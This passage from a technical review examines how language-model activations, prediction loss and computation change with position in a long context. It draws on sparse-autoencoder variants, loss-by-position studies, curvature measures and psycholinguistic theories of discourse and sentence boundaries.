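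The extra variety doesn't always help. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about a long set of paragraphs, the entropy kept rising as more text was included, but accuracy rose and then fell. A higher dimension late in a context could therefore reflect distractions as well as useful content.

### Splitting an activation into predictable and novel parts

As an alternative to ordinary SAEs, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis. It writes each activation as the sum of a predictable part, built from earlier activations, and a novel part:

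xₜ ≈ Dz_p,ₜ + Dz_n,ₜ,

z_p,ₜ = attention(xₜ; x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

z_n,ₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dz_p,ₜ)).

A single attention layer, trained together with the dictionary D, combines encodings of the earlier activations into the predictable code z_p. The function σ then keeps only the strongest features of what is left, as in an ordinary SAE, to give the novel code z_n. The sparsity limit applies only to z_n, so z_p can use any number of features. Because the current activation supplies the attention query, "predictable" again means only that the past can express this part of the activation, which is weaker than being able to forecast it from the past alone.

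The researchers trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It explained 73% of the variance in activations on stories, 79% on web pages and 75% on code, about as much as the best SAE they trained. A version with only the predictable part explained 29% to 40%.

| Text | Share of norm: predictable | Share of norm: novel | Variance explained: predictable | Variance explained: novel |
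|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 11% | 64% |
| Web pages | 80.5% | 19.5% | 17% | 66% |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 14% | 65% |

The predictable part's share of roughly 80% and the result of the projection onto 500 earlier tokens measure different things, although Lubana and colleagues note that the two figures agree. The projection explained up to 80% of the variance after the researchers had subtracted the average activation, whereas the predictable part makes up most of the norm but explains little of the variance. A vector that never changed would likewise be perfectly predictable, add a lot to the norm and explain no variance. Much of the predictable part is therefore probably the average activation, and the 80/20 division doesn't mean that four-fifths of an activation's content is context.

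However, the predictable part does contain some information from the context. The researchers placed nine random words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The layout was new, so the model could learn it only from the text. In a low-dimensional plot, the predictable codes clearly reproduced the grid, while the novel codes and ordinary SAE features reproduced it only partly. Replacing the last token's predictable code with the code for another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. In stories, the predictable codes also group tokens by event.

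These context codes occupy few dimensions. In the sequences studied, the predictable codes had an effective dimension of about 20 to 30, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel codes. At least over these lengths, context seems to add a slowly changing summary rather than a large set of separate facts.

The division also depends on the layer and the training run. In a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part no longer dominated the norm. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that would interfere with choosing the next word. In some training runs on Llama, the novel part suddenly came to account for almost all of the reconstruction, which the researchers fixed by changing how that part selects features.

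Luo and colleagues later found that Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 73% for a standard SAE. They trained every method on about 500 million tokens, half as many as in the original study. This may have put Temporal Feature Analysis at a disadvantage, because its attention layer added about 1.07 billion parameters at their dictionary size.

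### Giving each feature its own memory

Other methods decide in advance which features should carry context. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that text has high-level properties, such as meaning and intent, that stay constant across tokens, and low-level properties tied to a single word. It reserves part of the dictionary for the high-level properties and trains those features to stay similar on neighbouring tokens. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues instead used a method that learns how long each feature should last.

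In tests on ordinary SAEs, a feature's signal faded more slowly in real documents than in text made of sentences from different documents. Part of the signal in real documents remained at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. It fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.32, compared with −0.87 to −0.92 in the mixed text. If these rates held throughout, about 14% of the signal at one token's distance would remain at 512 tokens in real documents, and less than 0.5% in the mixed text.

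A document about cancer keeps mentioning cancer, so later words may activate the feature again. This result therefore doesn't show that the model stores the feature for 512 tokens. Mixing the text removes both the repeated mentions and any information about the topic that the model had stored, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Adding features from earlier tokens improved reconstruction only slightly. Features from the previous token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Features from 16 tokens back removed only about 0.02% in Gemma. The test let each feature contribute only along its own direction and used one distance at a time, so it could miss context stored in other ways. Still, the results don't suggest that ordinary SAEs miss a large number of persistent features.

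In the Persistent SAE that Luo and colleagues then built, each feature j has a state h that mixes its previous value with its new activity a:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t).

The SAE rebuilds the model's activation from these states. A feature with λ near 0 reflects only the current token, while one with λ near 1 averages over many. λ is trained separately for each feature, which adds only 16,384 parameters. The SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. In Pythia-160M it explained 93% of the variance, compared with 94% for the standard SAE, and in Gemma-2-2B both explained 73%.

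For most features, the learned decay was fast. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, so less than 2% of a feature's state remains after two tokens. Decay was slower in larger models, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Even the slowest feature listed as an example, a Gemma feature for cosmology with λ = 0.918, loses half its state in about eight tokens and has 0.02% left after 100. A signal that lasts for hundreds of tokens must therefore come mostly from the feature becoming active again, either because the text returns to the topic or because attention retrieves it.

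Slow features are still good indicators of the current topic. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the subject at each token. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe scored 0.80 using the slowest 1% of features, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It scored 0.56 using a random 1% and 0.83 using the whole dictionary. The slow features' advantage over random ones seems to come from averaging over recent tokens. In one test sequence, the cosine similarity between the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects, compared with only 0.03 higher for the same features' activity at single tokens.

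A Persistent SAE has about 500 non-zero states per token, but only about 22 features become newly active at each token. Most of the other states are small values left over from earlier tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the 80 largest states reconstructed activations as well as all 560 did. The number of non-zero states levelled off during training, but this number is an average over positions, so it doesn't show whether states accumulate along a text.

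Training on longer texts is a better test, because the SAE should learn much slower features if useful features last much longer in those texts. When Luo and colleagues increased the training length for Pythia-160M from 32 to 512 tokens, the median λ rose only from 0.122 to 0.151. The 95th percentile rose from 0.394 to 0.502, which corresponds to a half-life of about one token.

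## Whether later tokens take more computation to predict

In a long enough context, comparing a new token with all the earlier ones takes up most of a transformer's arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula in which these comparisons take as much arithmetic as everything else combined once the context is 12 times as long as the model is wide, or about 98,000 tokens at a width of 8,192. But a prediction may not need all the arithmetic the model does. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) points out that a standard model uses as many layers for a common word in a predictable context as for a rare word in an unusual one.

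Two measurements give more information about what a prediction needs: how well models predict the tokens at each position, and how much of the network they need to reproduce a prediction. The first clearly shows that context makes prediction easier, at least over the first few thousand tokens. The evidence that context also reduces the computation needed is much weaker.

### How loss falls with position

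The usual measure of prediction is the loss, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position within 1,024-token stretches of web text and found that it fell with position as a power law. They suggest that this reflects long-range correlations in language, or something general about the architecture and its training.

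Training explains part of the curve. Even fairly small models trained on only eight tokens at a time predicted the very first tokens better than the same study's largest models trained on 1,024 tokens at a time. Training on long texts seems to trade some accuracy at the start for better accuracy later, which makes the loss fall more steeply than the text alone would.

In the experiments that Shi, Ma and colleagues ran with different context lengths, the loss closely followed the curve

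loss = C₀ + C/l^γ,

where l is the number of visible tokens and C₀ is a floor. The returns diminish quickly. If γ were 0.5, four times as much text would halve the distance to the floor. The 3,000 tokens after position 1,000 would then help as much as all the text after position 4,000 ever could.

A perfect predictor can't do worse with more text, because it can ignore the extra text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds its theory on this fact and on the hypothesis that the best achievable loss falls as a power law. Real models can do worse with more text: in Shi, Ma and colleagues' question-answering test, Llama-3.1-8B was most accurate when it could see only the last 6,000 of about 16,000 tokens. Most of the Qwen3 models they tested also did best with only part of the text on three of four tasks. On the fourth, which involves tracking the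 values of variables, accuracy kept improving with more text.

### What distant text adds

*Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains how to read a curve of loss against position. In its dataset, LongCrawl64, each sequence starts at a random point and wraps around, so late positions are no harder than early ones on average. If the loss is lower at position 100 than at position 90, the ten most distant tokens must have helped the model predict. If the curve is flat, either the distant tokens are useless or the model can't use them.

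*MesaNet* (2025) warns that a running average of the loss over all positions so far can keep falling after the loss at individual positions has levelled off or started to rise, so it is no substitute for the loss at each position. If the loss is 3.0 for the first 1,000 tokens and 2.0 from then on, the running average still falls from 2.5 at position 2,000 to 2.1 at position 10,000.

*COBS* (2026) measured loss by position on LongCrawl64 texts of 32,000 tokens, mostly in models with about 1.2 billion parameters. At late positions, loss stayed flat with the paper's own method, which lets each token attend only to selected blocks of text, but rose with weaker selection methods. The paper takes the flat loss as a sign that the model uses distant tokens. By the reasoning in *Forgetting Transformer*, it shows only that additional text no longer improved predictions and did not yet make them worse.

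Books give better evidence that distant text helps. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A model that could attend only to the last 8,000 tokens fell further behind one with full attention as the context grew, so text more than 8,000 tokens back must still have improved the full-attention model's predictions.

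The benefit of distant text may be concentrated in a few tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on government reports of about 32,000 tokens, once with the full context and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. For 1.42% of tokens, the model gave the correct token a probability above 13.5% with the full context, and distant text had raised that probability more than sevenfold. The average report had 466 such tokens, but the number ranged from 6 to 7,127. Another 25.2% of tokens were also easy to predict with the full context, but slightly or substantially easier with the recent text alone. For most tokens late in a long document, distant text makes little difference or makes prediction harder.

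Text can also suddenly become harder to predict. Tandon and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 8,000 tokens from a book, followed by an 8,000-token continuation written by another model. The loss jumped where the generated text began and then gradually fell, probably because Qwen adapted to the new style. A long conversation changes author at every turn, so the loss may not change as smoothly as it does over a book.

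### Computation density, step by step

Kervadec and colleagues measure computation density using a graph in which each edge carries one vector, such as the one an attention head moves from an earlier token to the current token. With 32 heads, attention adds 320 edges per layer at the 10th token and 32,000 at the 1,000th.

They score each edge by adding up the absolute values of the numbers in its vector. Starting from the final activation of the last token, they work backwards and keep every connected edge whose score exceeds a threshold. They then set all the other edges to zero and compute the prediction again.

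To compare the new probabilities Q with the original ones P, they use the total variation distance,

δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. If the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pruned model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2. The researchers prefer this to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which very unlikely tokens can dominate.

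Repeating this at 15 thresholds gives the error curve, and the density is the area under it. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density would be 0.5. If it fell in a straight line to 0 with only 10% of the edges, the density would be 0.05.

The researchers applied this to 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia articles. On average, the error fell almost linearly as more edges were kept, so these models don't seem to rely on a small core of important edges. In OLMo2-7B, keeping 30% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token but not the rest of the distribution.

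Density varied widely between fragments. Fragments with high density in one model tended to have high density in the others (the average rank correlation between two models was 0.48), so some of the variation must come from the text. Density also tended to be higher when the model's prediction of the next token was less certain, but the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.28, so uncertainty accounted for at most 8% of the variation.

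The researchers measured the effect of context in a separate experiment. Each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters continued 660 short prompts by 30 tokens. The researchers used regression to predict the density of each generated word from its frequency and position. Rarer words had higher density in all five models. Density fell steadily with position in three models and stayed flatter in the other two, although the first few generated words had higher density in every model.

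### Why lower density may not mean less computation

These results cover very short texts. The Wikipedia fragments average 20 words, and the prompts and continuations together come to about 45, so the results don't show what happens at position 1,000 or 100,000.

Position is also confounded with authorship, because people wrote the prompts and the models wrote the continuations. Kervadec and colleagues suspect that human text raises density because it is less familiar to the model. If so, density could be falling because more of the preceding text is the model's own, and it might not fall in a long document written by a person. Having the models read human text of the same length would test this.

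Another problem is that the graph itself grows with the text. A 45-token text has about nine times as many edges as a 15-token text, so even if the share of edges needed for a prediction halved, the number needed would more than quadruple.

The share of edges that a prediction needs can also fall when the computation stays the same. Suppose a prediction needs 1,000 of 2,000 edges, and further text adds 2,000 edges that contribute almost nothing. The share drops from 50% to 25%, though the prediction still needs the same 1,000 edges. Many of the edges added by a longer text probably do contribute almost nothing, since attention spreads over more tokens.

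The graph also includes the computation for all earlier tokens, whose results are already in the key-value cache when the model reaches a new token. Counting only the edges that lead into the new token's own activations would give a better estimate of the computation that token requires.

The size of an edge is only a rough measure of its importance. A large vector may have no effect if a later layer cancels it, and a small one may determine which of two likely words the model predicts. Size is still somewhat informative, since keeping the largest edges in OLMo2-7B preserved the prediction better than keeping the same number at random. But a better selection method could find smaller sets that work equally well, which would lower the measured density. Setting edges to zero can also produce activations unlike any the model normally has, so some of the error may come from the removal method.

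The neuron counts of Cetin and colleagues avoid most of these problems. These counts also fell with position, but mainly over the very first tokens. It is still an open question whether later predictions in long contexts need less computation.

### How activations can carry more while prediction gets easier

Prediction can get easier while intrinsic dimension rises, because information about the past can narrow the range of likely next tokens. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses a simple case in which each text records flips of one coin, and every possible bias is equally common. The best predictor only has to count the heads. After n flips with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip.

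Across many such texts, all n + 1 possible counts are equally likely, so the count carries log₂(n + 1) bits of information. The table compares this with the lowest possible loss on the next flip.

| Flips read | Information in the count | Loss on the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1.000 bits |
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 0.777 bits |
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 0.728 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.722 bits |

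As the number of flips grows, the predictor distinguishes more cases and its loss falls towards a floor of 0.721 bits, but the calculation for each flip stays the same. Most of the later information hardly improves the prediction. Between 100 and 1,000 flips, the information in the count grows by 3.3 bits, while the loss falls by only 0.006 bits.

Shi, Ma and colleagues give an example of information that an activation holds for later use. A model reads "1 + 2 equal" one character at a time. The next character is "s", but it is useful to already have the answer, 3.

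They tested this idea with a small transformer that read 60 random bits, some of them hidden, and then a token that selected one of 100 questions. Each question was whether two particular bits differed. Because the question came after the bits, the model's best strategy was to work out every answer it could in advance, although it would need only one. The loss fell from 0.465 with 17 visible bits to 0.061 with 50, in both cases within 0.001 of the theoretical minimum. The estimated entropy of the activations rose almost linearly as the loss fell.

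In this task, work done early could reduce the computation needed at the final step, because the model would only have to pick out an answer it had already computed. A transformer could instead leave the bits in its cache and compare them once the question arrived, which would leave the work for the end. The experiment didn't measure how much computation the final step took.

### Curvature and uncertainty

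In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) looked for a geometric sign that the next token is easy to predict. They treated the activations of successive tokens at one layer as points on a path. If xₖ is the activation of token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between consecutive steps. It is 0° on a straight path and about 120° if the activations are unrelated vectors of equal length. A straighter path should be easier to extrapolate, so the model should be more certain of the next token.

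In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the average curvature over the last few tokens correlated with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where the paths were straightest, but it peaked at about 0.15, so curvature explains only about 2% of the variation in entropy. The norm of the activations correlated with entropy more weakly, or only in later layers.

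The researchers also altered single activations by a fifth of the length of a step. Changes within the plane of the two most recent steps had a consistent effect, with higher curvature giving higher entropy. Changes in random directions, or in the directions in which activations vary most overall, had no consistent effect. This gives better support than the correlation does for the idea that the model's uncertainty depends on the shape of the path.

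In a third test, they trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. This slightly lowered the entropy of the predictions but left the loss about the same, so the models became more confident without becoming more accurate. The comparison used only sentences in which the training had changed the curvature as intended, which may have made the effect look more consistent than it is.

King and colleagues did not compare curvature at different token positions. If context makes prediction easier by straightening the path, the curvature over a fixed passage should fall as more of the same document precedes it. It should fall less, or not at all, when the preceding text comes from unrelated documents.

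## How the findings compare with theories of discourse processing

Psychological theories disagree about what builds up in people's minds as they read or listen, but most hold that people release it when a clause, sentence or event ends. If a language model worked this way, its load would rise and fall with the structure of the text instead of growing steadily with token position.

### What builds up in people, and when they release it

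*Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) describes comprehension as a series of cycles. It treats a text's meaning as a list of propositions, each joining a predicate to its arguments, as in (COMPLAIN, STUDENT). In each cycle the reader takes in a chunk of propositions, often one sentence's worth, and links them to earlier ones that share an argument. The reader then keeps only a few in a short-term buffer for the next cycle. If nothing in the buffer connects to the next chunk, the reader has to search memory or infer a link, which takes effort.

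Their worked example is a paragraph of five sentences with 7, 12, 9, 9 and 9 propositions, and a buffer that holds four. Counting those carried over in the buffer, the reader handles 7, 16, 13, 13 and 13 propositions in turn. The working load stops growing after the second sentence and drops back to four between sentences, while the stored record of the text grows to 46.

One central proposition, about clashes between police and the Black Panthers, stays in the buffer throughout. If each cycle gives a proposition a chance p of later recall, its chance of recall after k cycles is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, the chance is 30% after one cycle and 83% after five. This could explain why people recall the central propositions of a text two or three times as often as minor ones.

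In *Language Comprehension as Structure Building*, Gernsbacher (1991) proposes that people lay a foundation for a mental structure and map related information onto it. When new information doesn't fit, they shift to a new substructure, and the old one becomes hard to access. On this theory, the amount of accessible detail grows within an episode and drops at its end. Effort should be highest at the start, while people lay the foundation. *Cross-codal integration of bridging-event information in narrative understanding* supports this with evidence that people spend longer on the first sentence or picture of a story than on later ones.

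In Gernsbacher's experiments, people forgot recent details fastest when a new clause, sentence or episode began, even in stories without words. The structure of the material mattered more than the amount, so she doubts that people forget because their short-term memory is full. She also found that context can reduce the number of active meanings. In "He dug in the garden with the spade", the playing-card meaning of "spade" is active at first but fades within half a second. If models do something similar, the number of active features could fall as a text makes its subject clear.

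Event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues proposed in 2007, attributes the release to failed predictions. People keep a working model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. According to *Organisation of event files*, they experience a boundary and update or flush the model when its predictions become inaccurate enough. Prediction error should then stay low for most of an event and spike at its end. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* gives the example of a hot dog over a fire, which warms predictably for minutes and then suddenly browns. Prediction error is only one candidate for the trigger, and *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* describes which signal is responsible as an open question.

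Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory applies within a sentence. Warren and Gibson (2002) describe the theory's two kinds of processing effort: storage, for keeping track of incomplete dependencies, and integration, for connecting a new word to the structure so far. Gibson (1998) measures storage by the number of syntactic categories still needed to finish the sentence. A complete sentence needs none, so storage returns to zero at every full stop, however long the text is. In two reading studies, Grodner and Gibson (2005) found that the difficulty of integrating a word depends heavily on how much material separates it from the words it connects to. Gibson (2025) still attributes many effects in behaviour and brain activity to the distance between connected words.

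These quantities behave differently in the passage "The dog that the boy found barked. It wanted food." A dependency links two words, such as a verb and its subject, and stays open from the earlier word until the later one.

| Word | Dependencies still open | Nouns and verbs crossed by dependencies that end here | Entities mentioned so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 |
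| that | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| boy | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| found | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| barked. | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| It | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| wanted | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| food. | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The number of open dependencies rises to four and falls to zero within the first sentence. In a novel made of such sentences, this column would show the same pattern on page 300 as on page 1, while the number of entities would keep growing, though more slowly as characters recur. The dependency count also relies on hindsight, because at "dog" it already includes the link to "found", which no reader could foresee.

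### Why a sentence ends where it does

Christiansen and Chater's now-or-never bottleneck is the idea that speech vanishes as people hear it, so listeners have to recode it quickly into something more compact or lose it. The amount of raw detail in memory should therefore stay small throughout a text and drop each time the listener recodes a stretch. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) combines this idea with Gibson's two costs to explain where sentences end.

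They began with a simulation that generates artificial words along with abstract events that open, maintain and close dependency-like relations. At each step t it computes a pressure

Pₜ = ρPₜ₋₁ + aMₜ + bIₜ + γSₜ.

M is the number of open relations, I is the distance spanned by relations that close at this step, and S is the surprisal of the new word given a fading average of recent words. The constant ρ sets how much pressure carries over, and a, b and γ are weights.

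A sigmoid function turns the pressure into a number q between 0 and 1. No segment boundary can occur while any relation is open, and a higher q makes relations more likely to close. Once all relations are closed, the simulation chooses between placing a boundary, adding an ordinary event and opening a new relation, with weights q, 1 and c(1 − q), where c is a constant. Even at the highest pressure, when q is 1, it places a boundary only half the time. A boundary resets the pressure and the context.

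The researchers picked the settings whose output best matched natural language in dependency lengths and word frequencies. Over 500 runs, boundaries came about 18 events apart, while relations spanned about four events. Segment lengths had a long right tail, as sentence lengths do. In a control, complete segments ended with a fixed probability, set to give the same average length. Lengths varied more in the control, so pressure has an effect beyond the requirement that a segment be complete.

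Near the boundaries, the number of open relations fell and integration cost peaked, while surprisal peaked just afterwards. Some of this follows from the simulation's rules, because a segment can end only when no relation is open, and resetting the context removes information that made the next word predictable. The simulation therefore shows that these pressures are enough to produce sentence-like units, but it is weak evidence that human sentences arise this way.

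The data from people are more informative. In an earlier experiment, 50 listeners marked boundaries while listening to 97 extracts of spontaneous speech, with transcripts that had no sentence punctuation. He, Homan and Hinzen used 5,140 word positions from that experiment to test which factors predict a boundary. They measured semantic mismatch as the cosine distance between a word's embedding and the average embedding of the four words before it.

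| Predictor | Odds ratio for a boundary |
|---|---|
| Dependencies open after the word | 0.689 |
| Integration cost at the word | 1.094 |
| Semantic mismatch | 1.158 |
| Dependencies open after the previous word | 1.581 |
| Average open over the previous three words | 1.014 (not significant) |

Each ratio is the factor by which the odds of marking a boundary change when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. If listeners would otherwise mark a boundary 20% of the time, a one-standard-deviation rise in the number of dependencies still open after the current word lowers this to about 15%, and the same rise in the number open after the previous word raises it to about 28%. The last two rows come from an extended analysis of 3,660 positions.

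These estimates control for prosody, grammatical boundaries and position in the extract. The first three associations also held when the researchers left out the ends of the largest syntactic units, where the number of open dependencies must be zero. Listeners apparently respond to a drop in load, as at "found" in the dog passage, where the number of open dependencies falls from four to one. But a word that completes several dependencies usually also ends a phrase, and the grammatical annotations may not capture all these endings.

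Reading times show a similar pattern. People reading stories one word at a time slowed down at the last word of a sentence and sped up immediately afterwards. Integration cost and semantic mismatch also peaked at the last word. These two measures didn't fully account for the slowing, because knowing whether a word ended a sentence still helped predict reading times.

### The end of a sentence in a language model

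He, Homan and Hinzen then ran the same stories through Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, without resetting its context between sentences.

| Measure | Course around the end of a sentence |
|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | Highest at the last word |
| Curvature of the path from word to word | Rises just before the last word, lowest at it |
| Curvature of a word's path through the layers | Lowest at the last word |
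| Surprisal | Highest at the first word of the next sentence |
| Cosine distance from the previous word's activation | Highest at the first word of the next sentence |

The peaks in surprisal and cosine distance fit the theories of Gernsbacher and of Zacks and colleagues, in which a new unit is hard to predict and makes people replace part of their current representation. However, surprisal would be a poor detector of sentence boundaries because it depended mostly on semantic mismatch. Knowing whether a word ended a sentence helped little in predicting surprisal, but much more in predicting local dimension and curvature.

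Part of the curvature result could come from the way the researchers handled punctuation. They kept it in the stories and averaged the activations of all the tokens in a word, including any punctuation attached to it. The last word of a sentence is therefore nearly always an average of at least two tokens. Curvature here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two successive steps. If tokens had independent activations of equal length, the curvature would be 1.5 at a one-token word surrounded by other one-token words. It would be 1.33 at a word averaged over two tokens and 1.58 at the words on either side.

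The path would then seem to bend more just before the last word and straighten at it, as in the results, even if the model treated sentence endings like any other words. Real activations aren't independent, and words in mid-sentence can also consist of several tokens, so the size of this effect is unknown. Full stops could also affect local dimension, because they sometimes act as attention sinks with very unusual activations. Measuring one token per word and keeping punctuation separate would test both possibilities. Averaging is less likely to explain the peak in cosine distance, which doesn't depend on vector length.

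### Two kinds of dimension

A peak in dimension at each sentence ending may seem to conflict with the slow rise over token position that Lubana and colleagues measured, but the two estimates describe different collections of activations. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers took the 100 nearest activations to each word from the same story, in the last layer. They then used an estimator called TwoNN, which compares the distances r₁ and r₂ from an activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

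d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁)).

If the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first, the local dimension d is about 10. This dimension measures how many ways activations vary in one small region. Lubana and colleagues instead estimate the spread across many texts at one position, which can be large even if the local dimension is small.

The sampling also separates the two effects. If sentences average 20 words, about one text in 20 has a sentence ending at position 500, and about as many have one ending at position 5,000. The peak at sentence ends therefore affects the comparison across texts about equally at both positions and can neither create nor hide a slow rise. The curves for Qwen3-4B average over early and late sentences in each story, so a slow rise would lift the whole curve and leave the peak in place. Plotting the local dimension of sentence-final words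 against sentence number would show whether both effects occur in the same model.

### Events in a story

Events last longer than most sentences, so they better test whether a model carries a summary forward and then replaces it. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with well-defined event boundaries and ran Gemma-2-2B on the stories. They used Temporal Feature Analysis to extract predictable and novel codes, subtracted the average code, and compared every pair of tokens in a story.

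The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. The novel codes and ordinary SAE features were mostly dissimilar in both cases. The brain seems to show a comparable pattern. According to *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes*, brain activity stays stable while people map information onto the current event model and shifts rapidly at an event boundary.

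But the average similarities are weak evidence that the codes track events, because tokens in the same event are closer together than tokens in different events. If each code were just a moving average over 20 independent tokens, and each event lasted 30 tokens, the average similarity would be 0.52 within an event and 0.07 between neighbouring events, even though the codes would contain no information about where events begin. A fair comparison would use pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some with an event boundary between them and some without.

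The shape of the similarity maps is better evidence. A moving average would give a smooth band in which similarity fades with distance, but the map of the predictable codes showed blocks that seemed to line up with events, with smaller blocks for sub-events. Adding noise to the activations merged the small blocks into larger ones. In simple children's stories, an off-the-shelf clustering method also grouped the predictable codes roughly by event, but it grouped SAE features mostly by word, putting different occurrences of "and" together.

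Lubana and colleagues also split the activations into two parts of equal energy, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. On a scale where 1 means identical similarity structure, the predictable codes scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. If content about the current event changes slowly, a count of active SAE features could miss much of what builds up during an event and disappears at its end.

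### Whether information density stays constant

Sentence and event boundaries make prediction harder for a moment. Over a whole text, prediction should get easier as context builds up, unless writers compensate by putting more information into later sentences. Genzel and Charniak proposed in 2002 that they do, as Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) explain in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*. Let X be the next word, L the current sentence so far and C all earlier sentences. Then

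H(X | L, C) = H(X | L) − I(X; C | L),

where H is the expected surprisal and I is the information that earlier sentences add about the next word. Genzel and Charniak's constancy principle says that the left side stays the same throughout a text. Since I grows with more context, H(X | L) has to grow by the same amount, so later sentences should be harder to predict when taken out of context. With the simple language models of 2002, they could check only this consequence.

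The uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers choose wordings that spread information as evenly as grammar allows, because too high a rate causes errors and too low a rate wastes effort. This predicts a nearly flat surprisal curve, with no build-up and no spikes at boundaries.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls over the course of a text, which contradicts strict constancy of surprisal, although the decline slows so much that surprisal could look constant late in the text. Tsipidi and colleagues report that later studies with transformers found only weak evidence for constancy, and that surprisal fluctuates even where its average is stable.

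Researchers tested whether fluctuations in surprisal follow the structure of the text, using 347 *Wall Street Journal* articles and about 250 specialist texts in Spanish. They described each token's place in sentences and paragraphs, and in the nested spans of Rhetorical Structure Theory, which analyses how one part of a text elaborates on or follows from another. Both descriptions helped predict surprisal, and the rhetorical one generally helped more, but they explained only a small part of the fluctuations. Position relative to the start of a span was a better predictor than distance to the nearest edge, so surprisal seems to drift in one direction within a span instead of dipping in the middle.

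*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measures how surprisal changes over a story. The researchers ran Gemma 3 4B on up to 20 paragraphs of each illustrated story, in 13 languages, with and without the preceding paragraphs and the pictures. When the preceding paragraphs were included, surprisal and its variance fell over the story. The variance dropped sharply over the first few paragraphs and slowly after that.

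When the model saw each paragraph on its own, there was no consistent trend from one paragraph to the next. If L now stands for the current paragraph so far, H(X | L) stayed roughly flat while the I term grew, so the left side of the equation fell. Later paragraphs were apparently not dense enough to offset what readers had already learned. This contradicts the constancy principle, at least for short illustrated stories.

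Variance can fall just because average surprisal does, so lower variance doesn't always mean that information is spread more evenly. The paper illustrates this with the caption "A polar bear is swimming". Adding the picture cut the average surprisal from 4.44 to 2.55 but left the standard deviation at about 4.4, so the information became less even relative to its average. In the stories, the spread relative to the average usually stayed the same or fell, which makes the smoothing there more convincing.

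Earlier text and pictures helped most at the start of sentences and paragraphs. Qwen3-4B's surprisal also peaked at the start of sentences, so context seems to help most where prediction is hardest. Sentence length can therefore distort a comparison of early and late text. Suppose the first word of a sentence has three bits more surprisal than the others. This raises the average by 0.6 bits per word in five-word sentences but by only 0.15 in 20-word sentences. A conversation that moves from long explanations to short replies could then seem to become harder to predict only because its sentences got shorter.

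### A memory that does not have to compress

People release material partly because they can't hold it all, whereas a transformer with full attention keeps every earlier token in its key-value cache. In Kintsch and van Dijk's theory, a reader can also go back to the page, while a listener can search only what long-term memory has kept. But going back takes effort and is a last resort for when the buffer fails. A transformer attends to earlier tokens at every step, and comparing a query with a key takes the same arithmetic whether the key is five tokens back or 5,000.

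In Gibson's theory, related words are harder to connect the farther apart they are. This effect has no direct counterpart in a transformer's arithmetic, because the dilution of attention in long texts depends on how many tokens a head can attend to, not on the distance between two related words.

The closest counterparts of the human buffer and the stored text are the current activation and the cache, respectively. By this analogy, the theories predict that the cache grows, while the load in the activation stays bounded and drops at boundaries. The flat norms and the levelling-off of SAE reconstruction error are compatible with a bounded load, though neither shows drops. The rise in dimension across texts is also compatible with a bounded load, because it doesn't show that single activations hold more.

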